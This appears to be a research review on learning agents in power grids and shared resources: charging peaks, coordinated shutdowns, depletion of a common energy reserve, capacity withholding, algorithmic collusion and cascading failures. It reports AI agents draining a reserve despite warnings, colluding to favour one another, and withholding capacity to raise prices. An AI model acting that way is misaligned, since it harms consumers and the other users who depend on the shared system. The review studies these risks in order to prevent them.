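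### When charging raises the price

Han and colleagues assumed that the price stays the same however many batteries charge. That is reasonable for one household but not for millions, because their combined demand raises the price in the cheapest hour. In *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, Hirth (2026) reviewed 38 simulation studies of electric vehicles that respond to prices and found that 34 ignored this effect.

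Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of which had an electric car that charged and discharged to minimise the household's bill. When charging did not affect prices, the local peak in demand rose by 260%. When prices responded to the charging of a similar fleet across the country, the peak rose by only 5%. Both figures allow for the cars' additional electricity use; without that adjustment, the 5% rise would be about 25%. The cars still charged when electricity was cheap, but their demand evened out prices across the night, so they charged more slowly over a longer period.

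This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a shared price must create huge peaks, but it depends on cars being spread evenly and on electricity retailers correctly anticipating how their customers will respond. A national price barely changes when cars cluster in one suburb, and when only a quarter of local grids had so many cars, the peak in those grids rose by about three quarters. Hirth notes anecdotal evidence that retailers currently do not anticipate their customers' response correctly.

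Kühnlenz, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing Flexible Demand*, modelled customers who respond to prices set in advance. In their simulated market, utilities forecast the next day's demand from past consumption, and the market sets hourly prices to match. Flexible customers then see the prices and shift their consumption, which makes the forecast wrong. The utilities have to correct the difference at short notice, usually at a higher price. The system could handle a few flexible customers and even benefit from them, but a large number raised total costs. Price feedback therefore prevents controllers from all switching at once only if it reaches them before they commit to a plan.

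### Learning agents and the cheapest hour

Agents can learn on their own that the cheapest hour is crowded. In *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles*, Rate, Le Guern and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 cars, each with its own independent learner, connected to one transformer that could not always charge them all at once. The price was lowest when solar output was highest. If too many cars tried to charge, the simulator disconnected some of them at random.

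A fixed rule of charging in the cheapest hours is ideal when the transformer can serve every car. When it could not, that rule did worst, because it kept sending cars to the same hours and many left without enough charge. This happened least often with agents that learned using PPO or one of two similar algorithms, when there was capacity for between 20% and 50% of the cars. But these agents learned slowly, and with capacity for 30% they needed about 500 simulated days to outperform a simpler learning method. When ten PPO agents shared the transformer with ten of the simpler learners, the simpler learners quickly found a good solution, then became less successful as the PPO agents adapted to them.

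The agents learned to avoid crowded hours because they received no reward when an attempt to charge failed. A real transformer may overheat while every car charges normally, in which case the reward gives an agent no reason to choose a different hour.

Learning can reduce a peak in demand without removing it. *MARL-iDR* (van Tilburg, Siebert and Cremer, 2023) simulated 25 households whose agents decided how far to cut or postpone appliance use in return for payments, while another agent learned how much to pay. The ratio of peak to average demand fell by about 14.5%, but demand was still far from level.

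A common goal is also not enough to coordinate agents. *Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts* (Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy, 2026) describes a simulation of 25 buildings with batteries and heat pumps, whose agents shared a reward for keeping the district's total demand flat and the rooms comfortable. Demand averaged 24.8% above the target with independent learners and 37.8% above it with MAPPO. A hybrid, in which a central optimiser ran the batteries and local agents ran only the heating, reduced the figure to 4.8%.

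That comparison makes the hybrid look better than it should, because peaks and troughs can cancel out in an average. A measure based on the size of each hour's error is more relevant to simultaneous switching. On that measure, the hybrid scored 57.1% and the independent learners 61.5%, a small difference. While operating, the learning agents received the target but not the district's actual demand, so they could not tell when too many buildings were drawing power at once.

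### When disconnecting is the safe choice

In the charging problem, each agent gains by doing something different from the others, but in a shutdown each agent can gain by doing the same as the others. The following numbers are invented to show how this works.

Suppose eleven agents each control a battery supplying a small isolated grid, and each decides whether to stay connected or disconnect. If all stay, each gets a reward of 4. If any disconnects, those that stay are overloaded and each get −6. An agent that disconnects gets 1 if all the others stay, and 0 otherwise.

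Let p be the chance that all the others stay. An agent that stays can expect

4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

and one that disconnects can expect p. Staying is better when 10p − 6 > p, which simplifies to p > 2/3.

While learning, agents sometimes try random actions to see what happens. Suppose that each one disconnects at random 5% of the time. The chance that an agent's ten companions all stay connected is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which is less than 2/3. The average reward is then −0.01 for staying and 0.60 for disconnecting, so an agent that learns accurately from this experience will disconnect.

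Once some agents disconnect more often, p falls further and staying connected becomes even worse for the rest. All eleven can end up disconnected and earning 0 each, when they could have been earning 4. No agent can fix this alone, because it would get −6 if it were the only one to reconnect. This is a coordinated shutdown, in which several controllers disconnect at about the same time without being told to and without communicating.

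The size of the group matters a great deal:

| Other agents | Chance that all stay, at 5% random disconnection | Average for staying | Average for disconnecting | Random disconnection must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 3.50 | 0.95 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1.74 | 0.77 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.60 | 4.0% |
| 50 | 0.08 | −5.23 | 0.08 | 0.8% |

A pair of agents would pass a test with 5% random disconnection easily, and would give no hint that a larger group might fail.

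Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but one who hunts it alone does badly. Gathering mushrooms instead is always safe. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained pairs of agents on such a game. When the penalty for hunting alone was large enough, independent learners tended to settle on the safe option. Peysakhovich and Lerer explain that slight doubt about a partner makes an agent play safe, which gives the partner more reason for doubt.

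### A reward that counts only damage

The shutdown above required several agents to explore at once, but a badly chosen reward can make the same shutdown much easier to trigger. Suppose the designers want to protect the batteries, so an agent still gets −6 for being overloaded but earns nothing for supplying power. Disconnecting then always earns 0 and staying earns −6(1 − p), so staying is worse whenever there is any chance that another agent will disconnect.

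Giving the agent s points for each period of successful service changes the average for staying to sp − 6(1 − p), which is positive only when

p > 6 / (6 + s)

The required chance is 1 when s = 0 and 0.60 when s = 4, almost exactly the chance in the example that all ten companions stay. Designers therefore have to decide how much weight to give an hour of lost supply relative to a damaged battery, allowing for how often the other agents disconnect. An agent that disconnects under this reward is avoiding the only thing the reward penalises. It gains nothing from the shortage, so it is not withholding capacity to raise the price.

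### What would prevent the shutdown

The illustration assumes that a single disconnection harms all the other agents, which a well-run grid is designed to prevent. If the other batteries could absorb the loss of one, an agent that stayed connected would be unharmed as long as no more than one of its ten companions disconnected. The chance of that is 0.91, and staying would earn 3.1 on average. But spare capacity for one failure is not enough for a large group. With fifty companions, the chance that no more than one disconnects is only 0.28, and staying would again earn less than disconnecting.

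Reducing exploration helps if it happens early enough. Agents that begin connected and explore less than the limit in the table will keep finding that staying connected is better. But if they have already learned to disconnect, they will keep disconnecting after exploration ends. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) shows that in some two-player coordination games, raising exploration and then cutting it to zero permanently leaves the learners at one particular equilibrium, wherever they began.

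Even a tiny amount of continuing randomness can favour the safe option in the long run. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyses a stag hunt with one equilibrium worth 4 and another worth 3. As the randomness in the agents' choices approaches zero, they spend almost all their time at the equilibrium worth 3. Engineers can avoid this by stopping the learning before deployment, but faults would still disconnect some batteries at random. Agents trained to expect frequent disconnections may also remain cautious after deployment.

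A shared reward changes the calculation much more. Suppose each agent receives the total earned by all eleven. If one agent disconnects while the other ten stay, the total falls from 44 to −59, so the agent's own reward now includes the losses it causes the others. Staying is now the better choice whenever the chance that all the others stay is at least 6%, compared with more than 67% under separate rewards. But universal disconnection is still an equilibrium, because the first agent to reconnect would reduce the total from 0 to −6.

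Learners with a shared reward can get stuck on a worse action. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2018) uses a game in which two agents each receive 11 if both choose the best action, but −30 if one chooses it and the other chooses a particular alternative. Against a partner that chooses at random, the best action averages about −6, while a much poorer but safer one averages nearly 2. The agents are therefore drawn away from the best action before they learn to choose it together. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that partly rewarding one agent in a pair for its partner's reward was almost as effective as doing so for both. In some five-agent games, though, even several such agents made little difference.

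Communication helps if the messages are reliable, because an agent that knows what the others will do doesn't have to estimate p. But an agent that intends to disconnect gets a reward of 1 if the others stay and 0 if they don't, so with separate rewards it has a small incentive to signal that it will stay. Observing what the others do is safer than relying on their messages. Palmer and colleagues embedded their game in a simulation of two firefighters, and most of the existing algorithms they tested learned better joint behaviour when the agents could see each other make the decisive choice than when they couldn't. A new algorithm, which ignored episodes with unusually poor results, learned the best behaviour in both cases.

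*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) uses even less communication. After each step, its agents learn only whether they all chose the same action, and they update their estimates only if they did. In the battery example, they would compare 4 for everyone staying with 0 for everyone disconnecting, and would choose to stay. Eleven agents exploring separately would seldom all try the same new action, so for large groups the method synchronizes their exploration. It worked with up to 200 agents, but it assumes that they are interchangeable and is vulnerable to any that behave differently. If a fault disconnected one battery, all the others would be left exposed.

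### Has anyone observed it?

None of these experiments shows agents learning a coordinated shutdown in a model of infrastructure, though such an experiment may exist. The stag-hunt results come from abstract games, simple grid worlds and a video game. Palmer and colleagues used simulated firefighters, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used a classic two-choice dilemma and a fishery. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which trading agents in a smart grid copy one another until prices collapse.

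The charging studies do not settle the matter. An agent that finds a crowded hour can do better immediately by moving to a quieter one, whereas an agent that reconnects alone to a failing grid does worse, so success in the first situation is weak evidence about the second. If agents had also learned that others tend to disconnect when the frequency is low, a dip in frequency would lower every agent's estimate of p at the same moment, which could give even agents that normally stay connected a reason to leave.

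## Do learning agents exhaust or withhold shared resources?

An agent that disconnects to protect itself can cause a shortage but gains nothing from it. Agents can also cause shortages while connected, by draining a store that others rely on or by withholding capacity from a market because scarcity raises the price. Both trained agents and language models have depleted shared resources in simple simulations. The evidence on withholding extends beyond such simulations to a study of real bids in Australia's electricity market.

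### Demand and renewal

Groundwater and fisheries are common-pool resources: it is hard to keep users out, and whatever one user takes is unavailable to the rest. Many such resources renew themselves at a rate that depends on how much is left. A standard formula from fisheries research is

renewal = r S (1 − S/K)

S is the current stock, K is the most that the resource can hold, and r sets how fast it renews. Renewal stops when the resource is empty, because nothing is left to grow from, and when it is full, because there is no room to grow. It peaks at rK/4, when the resource is half full. The demand ratio is total demand divided by this peak. If the ratio is 1 or less, the resource can meet demand indefinitely, provided that users keep the stock high enough. If it is above 1, no level of stock renews fast enough to meet demand, so users must either cut back or run the resource down.

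The decline also speeds up. Suppose K is 60 kilowatt-hours, r is 0.611 and users want 11 kilowatt-hours a day. Peak renewal is 9.17 kilowatt-hours a day, so users want 1.2 times that amount and the stock initially loses about 1.8 a day. Once the stock has fallen from 30 to 15 kilowatt-hours, renewal is only 6.9 a day and the daily loss is 4.1.

### Four valves on one water supply

Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020), in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, simulated a water-treatment plant shared by four learning agents. Each agent opened or closed a valve to one sector, such as industry or farming. Its reward was the water it delivered plus a tenth of its neighbours' rewards. With all the valves open, the agents drew 0.1 units of water per step. The plant gained a fixed amount per step, which the researchers varied from 0.1 down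 to 0.03. At the lowest rate, demand could reach 3.3 times supply, so the valves had to stay shut about 70% of the time to avoid emptying the plant.

Pretorius and colleagues compared seven training methods. One used independent learners, three let neighbours share data such as observations or policies, and three also let them learn to send messages. In general, agents closed their valves more as water became scarcer. But at the lowest renewal rate, the independent learners and agents trained with two of the data-sharing methods closed them less than at the next-lowest rate. The researchers call this a tragedy of the commons, in which users pursuing their own gain ruin a resource they all need. When the reward counted only an agent's own deliveries, most of the methods without messages produced very little restraint at any renewal rate.

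A second experiment looked for equilibria, in which no agent could do better by switching policy alone. The researchers classed trained policies as restrained if they kept the valve shut more than 35% of the time and as greedy if they did so less than 25% of the time, then tested different mixtures in groups of four. For independent learners, two restrained and two greedy agents formed an equilibrium, although four restrained agents would have earned more in total. With two of the messaging methods, the equilibrium gave the highest total, but the greedy agents got more than the restrained ones. Restraint was the better choice for every agent only with the third messaging method, NeurComm, and only when the reward took the neighbours into account.

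Water keeps flowing in all of these states, so Pretorius and colleagues warn that "a seemingly working system" can be inefficient or unequal without any clear sign of failure. An operator would have to compare deliveries with what the plant could have supplied and check which sectors received the water. The plant is a very simple model and some estimates rest on samples with almost no variation, so the study shows that such states can occur but not how often they would.

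### Language models sharing an energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (July 2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested language models on a similar problem. Four copies of one model acted as households with a shared energy reserve. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 separately, with ten runs of 24 rounds for each model in each condition. They prompted the agents rather than training them by reinforcement learning in this environment, so the results are not direct evidence about MARL.

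Each household would use 10 kilowatt-hours at night but can do without 3 of them, and it has a surplus of 7.25 during the day. Even if it stores the whole surplus in its own battery, it is 2.75 short, which makes 11 for all four households. The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours, starts half full and refills according to the formula above. In each round, an agent decides how much surplus to store or give to the reserve, how much flexible demand to switch off, and how much energy to request. If the requests exceed the reserve's contents, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys expensive grid power to cover the rest. Heavy use also reduces the reserve's capacity.

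The prompt instructed each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run. It stated that draining the reserve would lower future capacity for everyone, including that agent, but included no instruction to cooperate or preserve the reserve. Agents could not communicate with one another or see each other's contributions and withdrawals.

In the main experiment, the researchers changed only the renewal rate. The table shows the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve was below half its capacity, averaged over the run and given as a proportion of that half-capacity level.

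| Demand ratio | Peak renewal (kWh per round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed peak renewal and overdrew it when demand was higher. When demand was 1.2 times peak renewal, their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak renewal (1.04 for GPT, 1.11 for Grok and 1.48 for Gemini), or about 11.1 kilowatt-hours per round. This is almost exactly the households' shortfall if they switch nothing off. The reserve ran practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs, typically between rounds 14 and 20. The households had to buy more than 93% of their grid power in the second half of the run, so the agents' early requests reduced their own later supply.

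The four households could have avoided this at full capacity by requesting about 1.8 kilowatt-hours less a night in total. That is less than half a kilowatt-hour each, out of the 3 that each could do without.

Allowing the models more reasoning helped only Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. The changes for GPT and Grok were small enough to be due to chance.

### Would self-interested users have drained it anyway?

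Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what self-interested users would do in the same model. Each of these users chooses what fraction of its surplus to contribute, how much flexible demand to switch off and how much to request, so as to get the best long-run service for itself given the others' choices. A round's score is

u = −(grid power bought + ½ × demand switched off)

and a factor γ reduces the weight of later rounds. With γ = 0.95, service ten rounds ahead counts for about 60% as much as service now. With γ = 0.90, it counts for about 35%.

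At γ = 0.95, the self-interested users had no reserve gap at any of the four demand ratios. Each had reason to preserve the reserve because it would need the energy later. At γ = 0.90, they overdrew the reserve, with gaps of 0.356 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.582 at 1.2, close to Grok's results. Self-interest alone therefore did not cause the depletion, and users who gave more weight to the future would have avoided it without caring about one another.

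The models' behaviour resembles impatience, but the experiment can't show that impatience caused it. The agents may have misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to plan. They saw only the next expected inflow, while the calculation used the full renewal formula. In a further test with faster renewal and higher demand, again at a ratio of 1.2, the models' gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72. Self-interested users with γ = 0.90 would have a gap of only 0.19, so that degree of impatience can't explain the whole gap.

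The renewal formula also makes depletion last longer than it would in a real battery. In the model, an empty reserve gets no renewable inflow and recovers only if the agents contribute. A real battery that runs flat overnight can recharge the next sunny day. The result is more relevant to groundwater or fish stocks, where the amount left can affect recovery.

The prompt's warning about future capacity did not prevent the overdraft, and warnings also failed in other settings. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated language-model agents competing for a limited supply of cheap computing time. Some pairs of agents gave each other priority and delayed the rest without being told to. Instructions to behave fairly were often not enough when the rules still let agents profit from unfairness.

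### How withholding pays

Withholding means keeping usable capacity off a market to raise the price. In a hypothetical market with a price cap of 200 per megawatt-hour, two generators can each produce 100 megawatts at a cost of 20 per megawatt-hour. Demand is 150 megawatts whatever the price. Competition holds the price at 20 unless supply falls short of demand, in which case the price rises to the cap.

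| First generator offers (MW) | Second generator offers (MW) | Price | First's hourly profit | Second's hourly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | 100 | 200 | 8,820 | 18,000 |
| 40 | 100 | 200 | 7,200 | 18,000 |

If both generators offer everything, they earn no profit. If the first offers only 40 megawatts, total supply is 140 megawatts and the price reaches the cap. The first generator then earns 40 × (200 − 20) = 7,200 an hour, although it sells less than half of what it could produce. Unless the grid operator has other reserves, customers who use 10 megawatts in total lose power. An agent rewarded for profit could find this strategy by trial and error, because it earns money only when it offers less.

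The first generator does not need its rival's cooperation, so this is market power and not collusion. Market power depends on size, because creating a shortage requires holding back more than 50 megawatts. If ten owners had 20 megawatts each and one shut down completely, 180 megawatts would remain on the market and the price would not move. At least three owners would have to hold back together. If four did, any one of them could earn 3,600 an hour by selling its 20 megawatts while the other three kept supply short. Collusion requires something to discourage owners from doing this, such as the expectation that rivals will retaliate.

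### Large owners and trained bidders

Simulated electricity companies have learned to withhold capacity through reinforcement learning. *Machine learning applications for electricity market agent-based models* (2022), a literature review, describes work by Bakhshandeh and colleagues in which generators did this and affected the price. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020) reports that prices rose steeply once a generating company using a learned bidding strategy controlled more than about 35% of capacity.

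Batteries present a newer problem because a regulator can't check their offers against a fuel price, as it can with a gas plant. A battery's main cost of selling now is the profit it could have made by selling later, which depends on a forecast. In *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets*, Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues (2026) studied 48 identical batteries with a combined power of 2.4 gigawatts on a standard test system with plenty of wind and solar power. They varied the number of owners from one to 48 and trained each owner's policy to maximise that owner's profit.

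A single owner charged and discharged the batteries more slowly than was best for the system. This preserved the difference between low and high prices, from which the owner profits, but raised total fuel costs. As the researchers divided the same batteries among more owners, the result moved steadily towards the lowest-cost one, so ownership alone explains the difference.

Brock and colleagues set out to compute where profit-seeking policies end up, rather than simulating companies that learn from experience. Their algorithm calculated exactly how each simulated outcome would change with the policy, which a real bidder could not do. The model also leaves out limits on how much electricity power lines can carry, so it can't show whether a smaller owner could raise prices in an area with few lines supplying it.

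### When do learning generators collude?

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) found that line limits mattered a great deal in a simulated market. Four generators learned how far above cost to price their electricity. The generators always offered their full capacity, but a high enough asking price can keep capacity out of use just as a smaller offer would. The researchers trained the agents in 18 versions of the market, combining three levels of demand, three degrees of difference between the generators' costs, and line limits either on or off.

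Without line limits, prices were only modestly above the competitive level. The generators had a combined capacity of 157 megawatts and demand never exceeded 96, so any three of the four could have supplied the whole market. With line limits, some areas depended on particular generators and prices rose much further, especially when demand was high and costs were similar.

High prices alone don't show collusion, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested for it in three of the markets with line limits by forcing one generator to abandon its learned policy and maximise its immediate profit. In the two markets with low demand, rivals responded by cutting their asking prices, which reduced the defector's profit, and later raised them again. This is the pattern of punishment and forgiveness that economists expect from tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement. In the third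 market, which had medium demand, the rivals did not punish the defector.

The researchers then trained new agents with almost no memory and little weight on future profit. The punishment disappeared, as expected if it depended on memory of the defection and the value placed on later rounds. But asking prices did not consistently fall, so part of the price increase came from the line limits even in the two markets that fitted tacit collusion. The third market's high prices probably came from market power alone.

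These agents never communicated while bidding, but they were not trained fully independently. They learned through centralised training with decentralised execution, and rival companies would not normally train their bidding software together. The set-up is closer to competitors buying their software from the same supplier.

### Shared software in Australia

Competing battery owners in Australia's main electricity market share software suppliers. They commonly use "autobidders", programs that calculate and submit bids for an auction held every five minutes. Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic handle two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) tested whether these programs, when bidding for one customer, protect the profits of the supplier's other customers.

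Batteries with the same software changed their bids together, but this proves little, because shared forecasts would have the same effect. The main test used capacity that went unsold because a battery had priced it just above the market price. Eschenbaum repriced some of that capacity at the market price and reran the auction with a replica of the market operator's software. The calculation, which included what the stored energy would have been worth later, gave the change in profit for the battery's owner and for other owners who used the same software.

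Eschenbaum found that batteries run by autobidders passed up profitable sales in the evening peak when selling would have reduced the profits of other owners with the same software. An autobidder that maximized only its owner's profit should not regularly miss such sales. The effect appeared when the software's supplier handled roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced close to the market price, and Eschenbaum found none below 30%. Above 70%, one owner usually held most of the supplier's capacity, which left too few cases to test.

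As a check, Eschenbaum formed 500 comparison groups from batteries with different software, matched for number and size. None explained the bids as well as the real group did. The estimated cost to consumers is about $5.5 million a year, based on a typical price increase of $1.28 per megawatt-hour. A regulator that looked only at who owns the batteries would count these owners as independent competitors.

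This evidence concerns shared commercial software. Eschenbaum analyses bids but not the programs' code, so the study cannot show that an algorithm learned to protect other customers' profits. A feature of the software's design might have the same effect.

### Does slow learning explain the high prices?

Many simulations of learned collusion use Q-learning, and critics argue that the algorithm's weaknesses partly explain the high prices in these simulations. A basic Q-learner updates its estimate only for the action it has just taken. Suppose an agent tried a low price while its rival was also charging a low price, and earned almost nothing. If the rival later raises its price, undercutting it would be profitable, but the agent still has the old estimate and seldom tries the low price again. Both agents can then keep charging high prices because neither has explored enough to discover that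 a lower price would earn more.

Several findings support this objection. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, describes one study in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude, and another in which collusion broke down when agents moved from their training environment to a different market. It also finds little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites work in which algorithms set competitive prices if they also updated their estimates for actions they had not taken. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes algorithms that had too little memory to threaten anyone but still reached high prices, either because they explored too little or because their experiments happened to coincide.

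Consumers pay the high price whatever its cause, which is why *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "collusion" for any price above the competitive level. But the cause affects the remedy, because better algorithms could lower prices that are high due to poor exploration but would not remove the incentive to withhold. In the example with two generators, an agent that could work out the profit from every possible offer would discover withholding sooner. Brock and colleagues' policies withheld even though they were trained with precise calculations instead of slow trial and error. The objection is therefore much weaker against withholding by large owners than against learned collusion.

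The objection that simulated markets are too simple applies to both. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou kept demand and costs fixed for 100,000 rounds of trading, which would take more than 11 years in an hourly market and almost a year in a five-minute one. A company could train its agents in a simulator, but they would then face unfamiliar rivals and conditions. In the study that the review describes, collusion broke down in that situation.

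Field evidence avoids that problem, although it seldom shows which algorithms companies use. In the German petrol study mentioned earlier, margins rose only after both competing stations adopted pricing software, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). If the software had simply been bad at finding competitive prices, one station's adoption might have been enough to raise margins.

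## How does one failure spread into a cascade?

In a cascade, one failure shifts load or stress onto other parts and makes them fail too. The shutdowns described earlier require many controllers to act at about the same time, but a cascade can start with a single broken line. How far it spreads depends largely on the system's margin, or unused capacity. Learning agents can use up this margin, and they can also disturb one another even when no equipment is overloaded.

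### Three lines

Suppose three identical power lines run from a power station to a city. Each can carry up to 100 megawatts. They currently carry 180 in total, or 60 each. If one line fails, the other two carry 90 each, which is still within their limit.

Now suppose controllers raise the total to 210 megawatts to make better use of the lines. Each line carries 70, which is still well below its limit. But if one fails, the other two have to carry 105 each. Protective equipment disconnects them before they overheat, and the city loses its entire supply.

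Together, the lines can safely carry at most 200 megawatts, the capacity of the two that would remain if one failed. Exceeding that limit causes no visible fault, because the meters only show each line at 70% of its capacity instead of 60%. An N-1 check, which simulates the loss of each line in turn, would reveal the problem. It helps only if it uses an accurate forecast of how much power the controllers will send, and if someone can make them send less.

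A learning agent could easily settle on 210 megawatts. Suppose it earns one point for every megawatt-hour delivered, a line fails about once in 10,000 hours (14 months), and a blackout lasts ten hours. At the higher flow, the agent earns 300,000 extra points between failures and loses 2,100 in the blackout. For the cautious policy to score higher, the designers would have to weight a megawatt-hour lost in a blackout roughly 140 times as heavily as one delivered on an ordinary day. Even then the agent might not learn the cautious policy, because a training run of 1,000 simulated hours has a 90% chance of containing no line failure.

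Several agents can use up the margin together even if each adds only a little load. If three agents each add 10 megawatts to the original 180, the total reaches 210. Any one of them acting alone would raise it to only 190, and after a line failure the remaining lines would carry 95 each and survive. Each agent would therefore pass a test on its own, as the car chargers did in the transformer example.

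### Why heavy loading matters so much

Real cascades involve not only overloaded lines but also swings in voltage and frequency, faulty protective equipment and operators' mistakes, according to *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007). Nearly all of these get worse when the grid is heavily loaded. When a heavily loaded line fails, it shifts more power onto other lines and causes a bigger disturbance, and operators have fewer ways to respond.

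Their CASCADE model simplifies this to 1,000 identical components, each of which fails when its load reaches 1. The starting loads are random and spread evenly between some minimum and 1, with an average of L. A disturbance adds 0.0004 to every load, and each component that fails adds another 0.0004 to all the others.

An increase of 0.0004 causes the failure of any component that was within 0.0004 of its limit. Since the loads are spread over a range of 2 − 2L, the average number of such components is

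λ = 1,000 × 0.0004 / (2 − 2L) = 0.2 / (1 − L)

The parameter λ is roughly the number of further failures that each failure causes in the early stages of a cascade. Cascades tend to die out if λ is below 1 and to grow if it is above 1.

| Average load, L | λ | Chance that nothing fails | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | Small cascades; large ones are extremely rare |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | Cascades of widely varying size |
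| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | Usually everything fails (80% of all cases) |

In the model, the risk rises sharply around a critical load, here 0.8. An operator who had safely raised the average load from 0.5 to 0.6 would therefore learn little about the risk of going from 0.8 to 0.9. Dobson and colleagues describe a similar threshold in a much more detailed University of Manchester simulation of a European grid with 1,000 connection points.

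Unlike in CASCADE, a failed line in a real grid does not add the same load to every other component. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) describes the model as too simplified to explain the sizes of real blackouts. The model is better evidence that a threshold can exist than of where any particular grid's threshold lies.

### Where the load goes

Other models represent the components as a network. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) describes one by Motter and Lai, in which every node sends one unit to every other node along the shortest path. A line's load is the number of paths that use it, and its capacity is (1 + α) times its load in the intact network. When a line fails, the paths change, and any line whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails. This repeats until no line is overloaded.

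The number α is the margin. In the three-line example, losing one line raises the load on each of the others by half, so they can carry it only if α is at least 0.5. The margin is 0.67 when the total load is 180 megawatts and 0.43 when the total is 210.

The model predicts that if α is too small, a network with a few very busy nodes can collapse after losing one of them. According to *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), the next overload may appear far from the first failure. An agent that observes only nearby lines could therefore overload a distant one without detecting it.

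Electricity divides among all the available routes according to their electrical properties, rather than following the shortest path. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested how much this matters in 40 areas of the grid that serves the eastern United States. They removed up to ten nodes at a time and compared two measures of the damage. The first used only a map of the grid's connections and counted how many generators each node could no longer reach. The second was the size of the blackout in a simulation that used simplified circuit laws.

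The two measures showed similar trends on average, but their correlation across individual events was only 0.477. Many failures that cut off less than 10% of the connections to generators still caused very large blackouts. The simulation also contradicted an earlier claim that nodes carrying little power could do disproportionate damage. Losing the ten busiest nodes cut off 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten least busy.

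### Grids that drift towards their limits

The models so far take the load as given. The OPA model, which Dobson and colleagues also describe, addresses why a grid would run near its critical load. It works on two timescales. Within a day, lines fail at random, the model reroutes power at the lowest possible cost, and overloaded lines may fail in turn. Over years, demand grows by about 2% annually and engineers strengthen the lines involved in blackouts. In the version in *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020), engineers also add generating capacity when its margin over demand falls to 20%.

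A lightly loaded grid has few blackouts, so there is little pressure to strengthen it, and growing demand uses up its spare capacity. Once the grid is overstressed, frequent blackouts prompt upgrades. As a result, the simulated grid settles near its critical load.

At that load, the model predicts a power law, in which large blackouts are rare but much less rare than if failures were independent. Dobson and colleagues find this pattern in records from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. In North America, the probability of a blackout of a given size is inversely proportional to that size raised to a power between 1.3 and 2. If the power is 2, blackouts above a given size become ten times rarer when that size is multiplied by ten. In that case, if damage is proportional to size, large blackouts do as much harm in total as small ones.

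The pattern in the records is better established than its explanation. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* analyses the same North American data plus four more years, and questions whether grids organise themselves in this way. The records contain only about 29 blackouts a year and may be incomplete. *Scale-free cascading failures* also finds too little statistical evidence that real grids drift to a critical point. Dobson and colleagues themselves mention a rival theory that also produces a power law, in which engineers distribute limited resources as well as they can to contain failures.

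If the drift is real, some ways of preventing small blackouts could eventually make large ones more frequent, as Dobson and colleagues warn. In OPA, blackouts prompt the upgrades, so a grid that avoids small ones may go longer without an upgrade while demand keeps growing. A learning agent that was good at keeping a stressed grid running might have this effect, although OPA contains no such agents.

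Learned control could also use up margin faster than engineers can replace it. A software update could raise the flow on the three lines from 180 to 210 megawatts overnight. If demand grew 2% a year, it would take nearly eight years to rise that much, which is long enough to plan a fourth line.

### Power and communications

A power grid needs a communication network to carry measurements and commands, and the communication network needs electricity. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews a model in which every node in one network depends on a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest cluster in its own network. Removing some nodes from the first network disables their partners in the second, which cuts other nodes there off from the largest cluster. Those nodes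 then fail and disable their own partners in the first network, and the failures continue back and forth.

For networks with random links, Havlin and colleagues give the fraction of nodes that must survive the initial failure for a large working cluster to remain. If each node has k links on average, the fraction is

1/k for one network alone, and 2.4554/k for two that depend on each other

With four links per node, a single network keeps a large cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes at random, but the coupled pair collapses after losing about 39%. The pair also collapses abruptly, while a single network shrinks gradually, so operators would have less warning. If enough nodes can work without a partner, for instance on emergency power, the pair declines gradually too.

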